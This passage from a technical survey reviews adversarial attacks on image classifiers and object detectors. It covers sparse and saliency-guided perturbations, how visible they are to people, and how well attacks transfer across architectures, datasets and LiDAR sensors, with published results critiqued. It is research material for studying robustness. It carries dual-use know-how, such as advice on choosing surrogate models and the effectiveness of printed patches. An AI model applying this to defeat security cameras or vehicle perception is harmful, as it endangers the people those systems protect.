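The perturbation moves in the same way. If $\epsilon$ is 10 and the perturbation at value 1 is +4, a half step towards +10 makes it +7. The mask then halves it, so the image changes by 3.5 there.

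In the example, the mask still adds up to 2, but three values now change. The sum is only a stand-in for the count, which is much harder to optimise. Imtiaz and colleagues report their success rates for at most $k$ changed values.

### The price in success rate

Tight limits on the size of changes make a sparse attack much weaker unless it can change more values. The table shows SAIF's results on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The last column is the largest L2 norm that the budget in the third column allows.

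| Largest allowed change | Success with 200 colour values | Smallest tested budget with 100% success | Largest possible L2 at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 100% | 100 values (0.04%) | 2,550 |
| 100 | 100% | 200 values (0.07%) | 1,414 |
| 10 | 10.2% | 3,000 values (1.12%) | 548 |

With each change limited to 10, SAIF had to change 30 times as many values, but the overall size of the change could be almost five times smaller. ResNet-50 was easier to fool, and SAIF succeeded on 50% of images with 200 values and a limit of 10. Forcing Inception-v3 to give a randomly chosen wrong answer was harder and took 5,000 values at the same limit.

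Imtiaz and colleagues judge the changes almost invisible, even when the limit is 255, though slightly noticeable on smooth surfaces such as a beige couch. This seems to conflict with the photograph in which 0.04% of the pixels stood out clearly. One possible reason is that Croce and Hein's attack pushes each pixel to an extreme colour, whereas SAIF's partial steps can leave changes well below the limit. Neither group tested its impressions on observers.

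Work on SparseFool, another sparse attack on classifiers, also points to a trade-off between the number of pixels changed and the size of each change. *SparseFool* (2018) reports that the noise is negligible when the attack changes very few pixels but can become quite perceptible as it changes more. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that a tighter limit on pixel values makes the changes less visible while keeping them reasonably sparse.

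### Hiding changes in texture

A single size limit for the whole image is crude, because a change that disappears in grass can be obvious in the sky. Croce and Hein instead give each pixel its own limit. For each colour value, their attack measures the variation among the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, then does the same vertically. It takes the smaller of the two standard deviations, and the square root of that number, $\sigma$, sets the limit:

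$$\text{new value}=(1+\lambda\sigma)\times\text{old value},\qquad -\kappa\le\lambda\le\kappa$$

The attacker chooses $\kappa$. One value of $\lambda$ applies to all three colours of a pixel, so the change mostly affects brightness. A pixel can't change where $\sigma$ is zero, as on a flat wall or a sharp vertical edge, where the colours differ from left to right but not from top to bottom. Croce and Hein rule out changes on such edges because they are easy to spot. Suppose a pixel in grass has a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its two neighbours in the less varied direction have values of 0.4 and 0.6. With $\kappa$ at 0.4, the pixel can change by up to about 0.06, or 15 on the 0–255 scale.

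The texture limits also make the attack much weaker. On CIFAR-10's small images, Croce and Hein's query attack reduced a standard classifier's accuracy to 2.2% by changing at most 10 pixels to any colour. With the texture limits, accuracy was still 52.4%, even though the attack could change up to 100 pixels. A white-box version with the same limits reduced it to 27.6%.

### Do salient pixels hide changes or expose them?

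A saliency map may direct changes to fur or leaves, which hide them well, but it can also direct them to a face or a smooth car door. When SAIF was used to try to make a classifier mistake one animal for another, the changes gathered mainly on the face, where people tend to look first. Attacks on outlines have a similar problem, because the sides of a bus or a door frame are often the kind of straight edges that Croce and Hein avoid.

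Dai and colleagues compared different locations for their Saliency Attack on 1,000 images. They measured visibility with most apparent distortion (MAD), a score based on a model of human vision. Lower scores mean less visible changes.

| Where the attack could change pixels | Success rate | Pixels changed | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visually prominent objects | 93.6% | 3.8% | 12.9 |
| Anywhere | 95.5% | 4.2% | 16.4 |
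| Outside those objects | 78.2% | 6.5% | 21.6 |

Changes on the prominent objects had the lowest MAD, at least partly because the attack needed to change fewer pixels there. Smooth backgrounds may also have made changes outside the objects more visible. But MAD does not model where people look, so it can't show whether viewers would notice a small change on a dog's nose sooner than a larger one in the grass behind it.

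The best pixels for an attacker to change would be those that are important to the detector and lie in textured areas. The attack by Ding and colleagues targets detectors and favours textured areas, but it probably changes far more pixels than most sparse attacks.

### What human observers have rated

There appears to be no study in which people rated sparse attacks on object detectors. The closest evidence comes from attacks on classifiers. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019), 18 people rated 360 attacked images, each shown beside its original, from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The images were made by applying six attacks, at five strengths each, to 12 photographs.

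MAD's ranking of the images was closest to the observers' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.973. PSNR and L2 both reached 0.958, SSIM 0.939 and L0 0.915, while L∞ reached only 0.645. PSNR and L2 tied because all the images were the same size, and for a fixed size PSNR depends only on L2. The study did not include LPIPS.

None of the six attacks was designed to be sparse, so L0 probably rose with the strength of the attack. Its high figure therefore does not mean that counting pixels is a good way to judge a sparse attack. Because the attacks were not designed to be sparse, the result that led Dai and colleagues to adopt MAD also may not hold for small local changes.

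Later work suggests that the best metric depends on the type of attack. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared human ratings with 15 metrics, including LPIPS, for six attacks that alter colours or regenerate parts of the image without a strict limit on pixel changes. No metric reliably matched the ratings for all six. For several of the attacks, the metrics barely correlated with the ratings, and a few correlations were negative.

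People also find small differences more easily when they can see the original alongside. Someone watching a security camera has no clean copy to compare, so a slight change in brightness could pass unnoticed, but a white speck on a dark coat looks wrong even without one. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey closer to this situation, in which 330 people saw one clean and one strongly altered example, then judged single images as altered or not. The changes were dense, with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Repeating the survey with limits on the number of changed pixels would measure how often people notice a sparse attack.

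## Do the attacks carry over to other detector architectures?

Some dense attacks carry over very well. Images that the OSFD attack generated using YOLOv3 cut the accuracy of most other detectors by more than 80%. Sparse attacks have done much worse in the few existing transfer tests, and most of the evidence on how to improve them comes from image classifiers.

### Why an attack might transfer

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* that the later parts of detectors vary a lot, but many detectors use the same backbone (the early layers), often a version of ResNet.

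Their results show that the backbone strongly affects transfer. They generated adversarial images against VFNet, a one-stage detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, using the dense gradient attack TOG with two standard additions that improve transfer. They then tested the images on seven other detectors.

| Target detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | mAP under TOG | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
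| DETR | ResNet-50 | 0.623 | 0.046 | 93% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 0.584 | 0.105 | 82% |
| YOLOF | ResNet-50 | 0.591 | 0.130 | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 0.622 | 0.168 | 73% |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 0.521 | 0.283 | 46% |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 0.717 | 0.405 | 44% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin (a transformer) | 0.656 | 0.372 | 43% |

Every target with a ResNet backbone lost at least 73% of its mAP, and every other target lost less than half. DETR lost the most, although it is a transformer detector, unlike VFNet. Its transformer layers process features from a ResNet-50, so if an attack badly damages those features, the transformer receives little usable information.

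Detectors trained on the same images may share weaknesses. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which attacks transferred better between detectors whose training sets overlapped more. Nearly all the detectors discussed here were trained on COCO, so the results may overstate how well an attack would transfer to a detector trained on private images.

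However, attacks do not always transfer well between similar detectors. Winter and colleagues used TOG to generate adversarial images against the YOLOv3 implementation included with TOG's code, which lowered its mAP from 78.7% to 1.9%. The same images lowered the mAP of another YOLOv3 implementation only from 75.8% to 59.5%. This test used TOG without the two additions, which may be why it transferred so poorly.

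### Why changing few pixels might make transfer harder

A dense attack makes small changes to many pixels, so it can still succeed if some of them fail on the target model. A sparse attack changes only a few pixels, whose positions and colours are chosen to suit one surrogate model. If the target relies on slightly different pixels, much of the perturbation has little effect.

Detectors also scale images to different sizes, which especially weakens isolated changes. Even the dense attack AFOG lost most of its effect after resizing.

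The sparse results on detectors are consistent with these worries. Bao's crosses scored at most 18% of the available points on unseen detectors, and Zhang and colleagues' outlines left most objects detected even when they covered 15% of each object's area. But neither test compared sparse and dense attacks under otherwise equal conditions, so they don't show that sparsity caused the weak transfer.

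### Relevance Attack on Detectors: ruining the saliency map

*Relevance Attack on Detectors* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that different detectors rely on the same parts of a photograph, so an attack that ruins the surrogate's saliency map should ruin the other detectors' maps too. RAD is a dense, white-box attack that changes the whole image until the map loses its focus, rather than using the map to choose pixels.

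RAD's maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation. The program assigns relevance to chosen outputs and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_n=\sum_m\frac{a_n\,w^+_{nm}}{\sum_{n'}a_{n'}\,w^+_{n'm}}\,R_m$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, $w^+_{nm}$ is the positive part of the weight from $n$ to neuron $m$ in the next layer, and $R$ is the relevance. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. At the first layer, this gives every pixel a score.

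In each round, RAD takes the class scores of the most confident boxes, 20 in the main tests, and computes one relevance map for all of them. It then computes the gradient of the map with respect to the pixels and uses it to change the image so that the relevance falls. RAD averages this gradient over several darker copies of the image to make the attack less specific to the surrogate. The attack runs for ten rounds and may change each pixel value by up to 16 in total.

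Chen and colleagues used YOLOv3 as the surrogate, cut its mAP on COCO from 33.4 to 0.7, and tested the same images on eight other detectors. The table also gives results for DAG, which attacks the predictions directly, and for a control in which they only resized the images and added random noise.

| Target detector | Clean mAP | Resizing and noise | DAG | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
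| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 16.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 19.1 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 22.3 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 35.0 |

Six of the eight targets lost more than half of their mAP. Hybrid Task Cascade kept 51% and EfficientDet 65%, so the paper's abstract is wrong to state that all eight lost more than half.

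The control shows that some of the loss does not come from the attack's design. On Faster R-CNN, resizing and noise alone caused a loss of 9.1 points, compared with 23.7 for RAD. The comparison slightly disadvantages RAD, because the noise had a standard deviation of 9, while RAD's changes had an RMSE of only about 6.5.

Much of RAD's lead over DAG comes from the darker copies. Without them, RAD reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 20.5, and its lead fell from 6.4 points to 2.9. On EfficientDet, the lead fell from 5.6 points to 0.7. Attacking the relevance map therefore helped, but by less than RAD's full lead.

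There is also little evidence that detectors share relevance maps. Chen and colleagues show example maps, such as three detectors' maps of a stop sign, but they don't measure how similar the maps are or check whether detectors with more similar maps lost more accuracy. They say the maps depend on the data, not on the model. By the standard of Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks, that would be a defect, because a map that doesn't depend on the model can't explain it. The eight targets also included no transformer detectors.

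Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a follow-up that would come close to a sparse, saliency-guided attack. It would drop the limit on the size of each change and alter only the regions that RAD changes most.

### OSFD: weaker objects, stronger surroundings

Ding, Chen and colleagues attack the backbone's features instead of a saliency map. Their dense attack is called Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion, or OSFD. It tries to weaken the features on an object and strengthen those just around it, so that other detectors confuse the object with its background. The attack maximises

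$$L=\sum_i\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_j\big(F_{ij}(T(\tilde x))-k\,F_{ij}(x)\big)^2$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\tilde x$ the attacked one, $F_{ij}$ the $j$-th of the $N_i$ feature values in stage $i$ of the backbone, and $T$ a random transformation. The constant $k$ is 3.

Suppose a feature value on a dog is 10 in both the clean and transformed images. The loss compares 10 with 3 × 10 = 30, and the attack increases the difference by lowering the value, which weakens the feature. Just outside the dog, the clean value is 0, but the transformation has shifted some of the dog's edge there and made it 2. The loss now compares 2 with 3 × 0 = 0, so the same formula raises the value and strengthens the features around the dog.

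The transformation rotates the image by up to 7 degrees around the centre of an object or of the whole image, resizes it slightly and blurs it. OSFD repeats this for 200 steps and changes each pixel value by at most 5.

Ding, Chen and colleagues used each of four surrogate detectors to make adversarial images from 2,000 VOC photographs, then tested each surrogate's images on seven other detectors. The table gives the average mAP of those seven. The middle column shows the earlier attack on internal features that did best for each surrogate.

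| Surrogate | TOG | Best earlier feature attack | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.373 | 0.272 | 0.118 |
| VFNet | 0.215 | 0.079 | 0.042 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.130 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin backbone | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.054 |

The random transformations are essential. Removing all three from the attack on Faster R-CNN raised the average from 0.039 to 0.195, which is worse than TOG's. Rotation mattered most. Using resized images to build the attack may also protect OSFD from the resizing problem that ruined AFOG.

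A sparse attack could use the same loss and transformations but limit the number of pixels it changes. It would probably be weaker than OSFD, because weakening the features of a whole object requires changing pixels across much of it.

### EBAD and the context-aware attack

Another way to improve transfer is to build an adversarial image using several surrogate models at once, but detectors have very different loss functions. For the mislabelling attacks in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023), YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. An attack that simply adds the two losses will mostly fool YOLOv3.

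Their attack, EBAD, gives surrogate $i$ the weight

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\sum_j L_j}{N\,L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is its loss and $N$ the number of surrogates. With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and both weighted losses come to 30.5. EBAD can also query the target detector. It raises or lowers one weight, rebuilds the image, checks the target's loss and keeps the better weight.

*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022) instead makes the false label more plausible. To make a detector label a bird as a table, the attack may also make it label a second bird as a chair or detect a chair that isn't there, because tables and chairs often appear together. The attack starts without these helper objects and adds one at a time until the target detector makes the intended mistake, using at most six queries.

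Both attacks are dense and used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates. The table shows how often each attack made a detector give an object the chosen wrong label in VOC photographs, with changes of at most 10.

| Attack | RetinaNet | DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Two surrogates, equal weights | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| EBAD, balanced weights, no queries | 30.9% | 12.2% |
| EBAD, balanced weights and up to 5 queries | 53.2% | 29.0% |
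| Helper objects with random labels | 19.4% | 17.4% |
| Context-aware attack | 22.6% | 20.2% |

Only the first two rows show pure transfer. A few queries roughly doubled EBAD's success, but the attacker must be able to read the target's loss, which most deployed detectors would not expose. The context-aware attack needs only labels and boxes. On DETR, most of its benefit came from adding helper objects rather than from giving them plausible labels. It succeeded 9.6% of the time without helper objects and 17.4% with randomly labelled ones, and plausible labels added less than three points.

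### The benchmark by Winter and colleagues

The papers that introduced these attacks used different images, limits and definitions of success. Winter and colleagues compared the attacks on detectors trained on COCO, using the VOC 2007 test images and an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table gives the relative drop in mAP. "Surrogate" marks the detectors that the attack used to generate its adversarial images.

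| Target detector (backbone) | Clean mAP | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | EBAD from YOLOv3 | Context-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 75.8% | surrogate | 70.4% | 67.3% | surrogate | surrogate |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% | 39.0% | 41.2% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 79.3% | 90.7% | surrogate | 89.8% | surrogate | surrogate |
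| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 53.9% | 54.7% |
| Mask R-CNN (small Swin) | 86.9% | 85.5% | 77.6% | surrogate | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| YOLOX (CSPNet) | 87.5% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| DINO (large Swin) | 89.6% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% | 4.5% | 3.8% |

In these columns, EBAD could change each value by at most 30 in total. The context-aware attack had a limit of 30 at each step but no limit on the total, so the two budgets are not equal. Both attacks look weak partly because they aim to relabel objects, and mAP may not be the best measure of that. Winter and colleagues queried only a surrogate for EBAD, so its results on the other detectors come entirely from transfer.

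OSFD transferred far better but took 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD. Attacks again transferred better between models with the same backbone. Images built on Faster R-CNN did the most damage to FCOS and DETR, the two targets that also use ResNet-50.

The benchmark has a separate table for localisation, meaning how well a detector finds objects regardless of their labels. Its rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error, so the mAP results are safer to rely on.

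The benchmark included no sparse attacks. Winter and colleagues excluded patches and chose recent attacks with available code, which left out all vanishing attacks. The results therefore show that a carefully designed dense attack can transfer between architectures, but not whether an attack that changes 0.5% of the pixels can.

### Is there a gap between convolutional and transformer detectors?

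Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers, but their table only partly supports this. OSFD images built on the convolutional YOLOv3 reduced the mAP of DETR by 89.5% and that of Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone by 85.5%. They reduced the mAP of YOLOX, which is convolutional, by slightly less, 84.3%. Among the transformer models, only DINO was robust to these images.

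EBAD's results don't consistently separate convolutional detectors from transformer-based ones either. DETR lost more accuracy than the convolutional FCOS, and YOLOX, which is also convolutional, lost less than Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone. A detector's accuracy on clean images is a better guide to how much it loses. The three most accurate detectors in the table lost the least to both EBAD and the context-aware attack, and one of the three is convolutional.

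The context-aware paper also tested two transformer detectors. On COCO, Deformable DETR was the easiest of the six targets to fool at every limit on the changes, while the original DETR was the hardest. The four convolutional targets fell in between. With changes of at most 20, for example, the attack succeeded on 43.2% of images for Deformable DETR and 20.0% for DETR.

So the claimed gap depends on DINO, which has the largest backbone and highest clean accuracy of the detectors, and a different attention mechanism from DETR. Winter and colleagues suggest that newer detectors also look more robust because none of the attacks used them as surrogates. That can't be the whole explanation, since no attack used FCOS or DETR as a surrogate either, and OSFD still reduced the mAP of both by at least 88%.

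The benchmark measured DINO's resistance to adversarial images built on other models, not its robustness in general. *Corrupting Attention* reduced DINO's mAP almost to zero by using the model's own gradients. DINO is also less resistant when the surrogate is more similar to it. OSFD images built on the Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone reduced its mAP by 40.2%, the largest drop that any attack in the benchmark caused on DINO. On YOLOX, those images were less effective than images built on YOLOv3.

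*Corrupting Attention* also reports a direct transfer test between DETR and a version of DINO, both with ResNet-50 backbones. Its adversarial images transferred in both directions and did better than those of earlier attacks. Researchers could test whether DINO's backbone or its detection layers provide the protection by running the same OSFD images on DINO with ResNet-50 and with the large Swin backbone.

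Attacks also transfer unevenly from transformers to convolutional detectors. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) created adversarial images using DETR and tested them on other DETR models and on Faster R-CNN. According to *Corrupting Attention*, the attacks transferred readily within the DETR family but much less well to Faster R-CNN.

### Patches from 28 detectors

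Studies of printed patches cover many more combinations of surrogate and target. Bayer and colleagues trained 280 patches, ten on each of 28 real-time detectors, and tested them on all 28. They trained each patch to lower the detector's highest score and placed it in the centre of a person's box, with sides three quarters as long as the box's shorter side. In a box of 100 × 200 pixels, the patch covers 5,625 pixels, or 28% of the box. The attack is therefore far from sparse, and it doesn't use a saliency map.

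Patches built on larger models usually transferred better than those built on smaller models of the same family, and the best came from the larger versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10. Liao and colleagues similarly found that their sparse attack transferred better from the more accurate of two CenterNet models. An attacker who can choose a surrogate model should therefore probably start with a large one.

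The least effective patches were built on YOLO-NAS, the transformer detector RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models. Patches from most other model families worked better against YOLO-NAS than its own did, and the same was largely true of RT-DETR. Since these patches were weak even on the models they were built for, the training method may not have suited those models. That is a simpler explanation than transformer-based patches failing to carry over to other designs.

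*AdvSerial* (2026), a study of patches against pedestrian detectors, found the opposite for another transformer. The table gives the share of successful attacks.

| Patch built on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.1% |
| D-DETR, a transformer detector | YOLO models | 74.1% to 74.7% |
| YOLO models | D-DETR | 16.2% to 61.9% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.8% to 29.9% |

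Patches transferred much better from the transformer to YOLO than the reverse. They transferred worst to Faster R-CNN, which is convolutional like the YOLO models. A single label such as "transformer" or "convolutional" is therefore a poor predictor of transfer, and a result in one direction is weak evidence for the other.

Some of a patch's effect doesn't depend on the surrogate. Bayer and colleagues also tried plain patches and found that all the detectors were sensitive to a medium grey. They suspect this comes from training, which often uses that shade to fill empty space.

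### Sparse transfer between classifiers

The most direct evidence on sparse transfer comes from *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026). Song and Jung used the classifier ResNet-50 to make adversarial images, then tested them on five convolutional and five transformer classifiers. The attacks changed about 10% of the pixels, or some 5,000 in a 224 × 224 image, which is about 20 times the share that Sparse-RS changed in the BlackCAtt tests. They changed each value by at most 10.

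Some of the attacks optimise each image separately. Others train a generator, a network that takes a photograph and outputs a mask and new pixel values in one pass. The generator learns from many photographs, so it should rely less on the peculiarities of a single image. During training, it minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda L_{\text{spa}}$$

where the first term rewards fooling the surrogate and the second penalises changed pixels. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance, but nobody knows in advance what share of pixels a given $\lambda$ will produce.

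Song and Jung adjust $\lambda$ after every pass through the training data. If $\rho$ is the share of pixels changed and $\rho^*$ the target share, the simplest version of their rule is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\lambda+\kappa\,\frac{\rho-\rho^*}{\rho^*}\Big)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the target is 10%, and $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ both start at 0.0001. If the generator changes 15% of the pixels, the error is 0.5 and $\lambda$ rises to 0.00015. If the share then falls to 8%, the error is −0.2 and $\lambda$ drops to 0.00013. The version in the next table also carries over part of the previous adjustment.

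| Attack | Pixels changed | Success on ResNet-50 | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 10.0% | 100% | 18.8% | 6.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 10.0% | 99.95% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| TSAA, a generator | 10.9% | 75.4% | 25.2% | 7.5% |
| TSAA with density control | 10.0% | 84.6% | 40.8% | 12.7% |
| GPG, a newer generator | 11.7% | 80.7% | 33.0% | 9.1% |
| GPG with density control | 10.8% | 83.1% | 42.1% | 13.5% |

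PGD0 and Sparse-PGD fooled the surrogate almost every time but rarely fooled another model, which is consistent with sparse attacks adapting too closely to the surrogate. The generators succeeded less often on ResNet-50 but transferred better.

Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the target. TSAA with density control fooled Wide ResNet-50, whose architecture is close to the surrogate's, 75.3% of the time, but it fooled the convolutional Inception-v3 only 11.9% of the time and the transformer Swin 7.5%. Density control made both generators slightly less effective against Inception-v3, VGG-16 and Swin. Similarity between the surrogate and target architectures seems to help sparse attacks at least as much as dense ones.

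### Do more pixels buy more transfer?

Letting the attack change more pixels helped a little when it optimised each image separately. When Song and Jung raised the limit from 10% to 12% of each image's pixels, average success on the ten targets rose from 12.8% to 13.7% for PGD0 and from 13.6% to 14.8% for Sparse-PGD.

With the generators, the choice of pixels mattered more than their number. At one stage of training, GPG with density control changed 9.9% of the pixels and fooled the targets 27.1% of the time, while plain GPG changed 15.3% and fooled them 23.2% of the time.

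Song and Jung also tested whether perturbing more pixels helps. Between training rounds, plain GPG dropped pixels covering 6.7% of the image. Adding them back raised its success by 9.2 percentage points, while adding the same number of random pixels raised it by only 1.6. For GPG with density control, random extra pixels always lowered success slightly. Perturbing more pixels therefore helps mainly if the attack can choose them well.

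A saliency mask can reduce transfer when combined with density control. EGS-TSSA is a version of TSAA that may change only the regions that matter most to the surrogate. Without density control, the mask raised TSAA's success on convolutional targets from 25.2% to 29.2%. With density control, success was 29.5% with the mask and 40.8% without it.

To find out why, Song and Jung tested the generator's changes before and after applying the mask. Before masking, density control raised the average success rate from 22.4% to 25.4%. After masking, the rate was 17.2% without density control and 16.7% with it. All the improvement came from pixels that the surrogate's map excluded.

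These results come from one surrogate, one dataset and one target share of pixels, and some of the training comparisons come from a single run. They also concern classifiers, and may not hold for detectors, which produce many overlapping boxes. Still, they are a warning for saliency-guided attacks. A strict mask made BlackCAtt's guided attacks less successful even on the detector that supplied the map, and a different target detector may rely on even more of the pixels that the mask excludes.

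## Do the attacks carry over to other datasets and sensors?

A small patch trained on COCO photographs cut the mAP of two VOC-trained detectors by almost two thirds, but dense attacks on ship detectors had little effect on models trained on other ship photographs. On LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, a saliency map made from one dataset worked nearly as well on another. There appears to be no cross-dataset test of a sparse, saliency-guided attack on camera images.

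### Three meanings of cross-dataset success

Sometimes "cross-dataset" means only that a method still works when rerun on new data. In *AdvYOLO*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a dense attack on two collections of aerial photographs and built new adversarial images for each, as Zhang and colleagues did with their outlines on street scenes. Such results show that the method works on more than one dataset, but not that a perturbation made for one dataset works on another.

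In other papers, one fixed perturbation works on images the attacker didn't use to make it. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a single patch and pasted it into every photograph in the VOC test set, which cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 2.90. The attacker doesn't need the photographs in advance but still needs the detector's weights.

The strongest claim is that an image or patch built using one detector also fools a detector trained on different data, because the attacker then needs neither the target's weights nor its training images. Overlap between the two training sets weakens this claim, since it helped attacks transfer in *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors* (Staff, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Bayer and colleagues cite.

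### A patch trained on COCO

The default DPatch is a 40 × 40 pixel square in the top left corner of the image. It covers about 0.9% of a 500 × 375 photograph, so it counts as sparse, but no saliency map guides its position. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained one version on COCO and tested it on detectors trained on VOC.

| Patch | mAP of Faster R-CNN | mAP of YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
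| Trained on COCO | 28.00 | 24.34 |
| Trained on VOC | 2.90 | 0.00 |

The COCO patch removed about 63% of the mAP on both detectors, compared with about 95% for the VOC patch. (The 0.00 is probably a mistake, since the paper's scores for the 20 classes average 3.4.)

This may not be a full cross-dataset test. The paper doesn't specify whether the surrogate for the COCO patch was trained on COCO. If it was trained on VOC, only the photographs were new. The two datasets are also similar, because both contain everyday photographs and COCO includes all 20 VOC classes.

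DPatch draws the detector's candidate regions to itself and away from the real objects. Its position hardly matters. In a test of another version, mAP was 25.51 with the patch at random positions and 25.14 with it in a fixed position. This makes a patch easy to reuse, whereas an attacker who uses a saliency map picks scattered pixels for one particular photograph.

### Small ships and large ships

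Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, ran a much larger test. They trained six YOLO models on each of seven combinations of three ship datasets, which gave 42 detectors, and used each one as a surrogate against all 42. Of the 1,764 pairs, 432 had no ship photographs in common. (One passage of the paper gives 1,332, which is the number of pairs that did.)

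The attack was a version of TOG that makes a detector detect ships that aren't there. It was dense, used no saliency map and changed each pixel value by at most 8. The table shows the average relative drop in mAP for surrogates trained on a single dataset. The figures for shared data are calculated from the paper's averages and include a few attacks on the surrogate itself.

| Surrogate trained on | Ships in that dataset | Target shares training data | Target shares none |
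|---|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | Mostly small to medium | 21.9% | 2.2% |
| SeaShips | Mostly large | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| SMD-Plus | All sizes | 10.3% | 7.4% |

When the paired models had no ship photographs in common in their training data, the targets lost only 2% to 7% of their mAP. Even these pairs shared some training data, because all the models apparently started from weights trained on COCO. The attack itself may be partly responsible for the small losses, since plain TOG also transferred poorly between two versions of YOLOv3 in Winter and colleagues' tests.

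Shared training data can't explain all the results in the table, because attacks from SeaShips surrogates worked slightly better against targets that shared no training data with them. The size of the ships probably matters too. Manasut and colleagues found that detectors trained and tested on ABOships-PLUS were the easiest to attack, and they attribute this to small ships that blend into the background. For ABOships surrogates, the table puts all of these easy targets in the shared-data column. For SeaShips surrogates, it puts the models trained only on ABOships in the other column. Comparing different surrogates on the same target would separate the effect of ship size from that of shared data.

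### Aerial photographs

AdvYOLO, the aerial-image attack by Dai, Wang and colleagues, generates adversarial images using a surrogate model that combines parts of three YOLO generations. It can change each pixel value by up to 20. The images reduced the mAP of seven YOLO detectors by a relative average of 67.53% on NWPU VHR-10, which has ten classes such as aircraft and storage tanks, and 90.71% on HRSC2016, which shows ships in ports.

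The datasets differ in object size, background and number of classes, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The average drop differs by 23 percentage points between the datasets. That is more than the increase of about 15 points on NWPU VHR-10 when the limit on each change was raised from 20 to 30.

Objects often fill very little of an aerial photograph, so an attack that stays inside their bounding boxes can be fairly sparse without a saliency map. For example, twenty 50 × 50 pixel boxes around aircraft cover less than 5% of a 1024 × 1024 image. *FFA* (2024) changes only pixels inside the boxes. It was tested on two aerial datasets and seven detectors, all with a ResNet-50 backbone.

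When the goal was to give objects a chosen wrong label, FFA succeeded more often on planes than on vehicles, which the paper attributes to the detectors' higher accuracy on planes. Among ships, however, the hardest to detect were the easiest to attack. The attacks' different goals may explain this contrast, because a detector has to find an object before it can give it the wrong label.

### One LiDAR map for every car

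A LiDAR sensor produces a 3D point cloud by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) reports attempts to hide cars and pedestrians from two LiDAR detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, using the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes.

They first made a saliency map for each object with a method called integrated gradients. The program moves the object's points from a base point $b_0$ to their real positions in $M$ steps. At step $N$, point $p_j$ is at

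$$p'_j=b_0+\frac{N}{M}(p_j-b_0)$$

With 25 steps, a point 2 metres from the base is 0.4 metres from it at step 5. At each step, the program computes the gradient for the predicted box that best overlaps the object, then combines the results over all steps. This measures the effect of large movements better than a single gradient.

The program then fits a grid of 64 × 32 cells to each object, as seen from above. It turns and stretches the grid to line up objects with different headings and sizes, and adds the grids from thousands of scenes to make one map per class. The car maps mainly mark the edges of the car, but PointPillars maps emphasise one corner, while SECOND maps emphasise an L-shape along two sides. The study compares the maps by eye and by how well they guide attacks, but doesn't measure their similarity.

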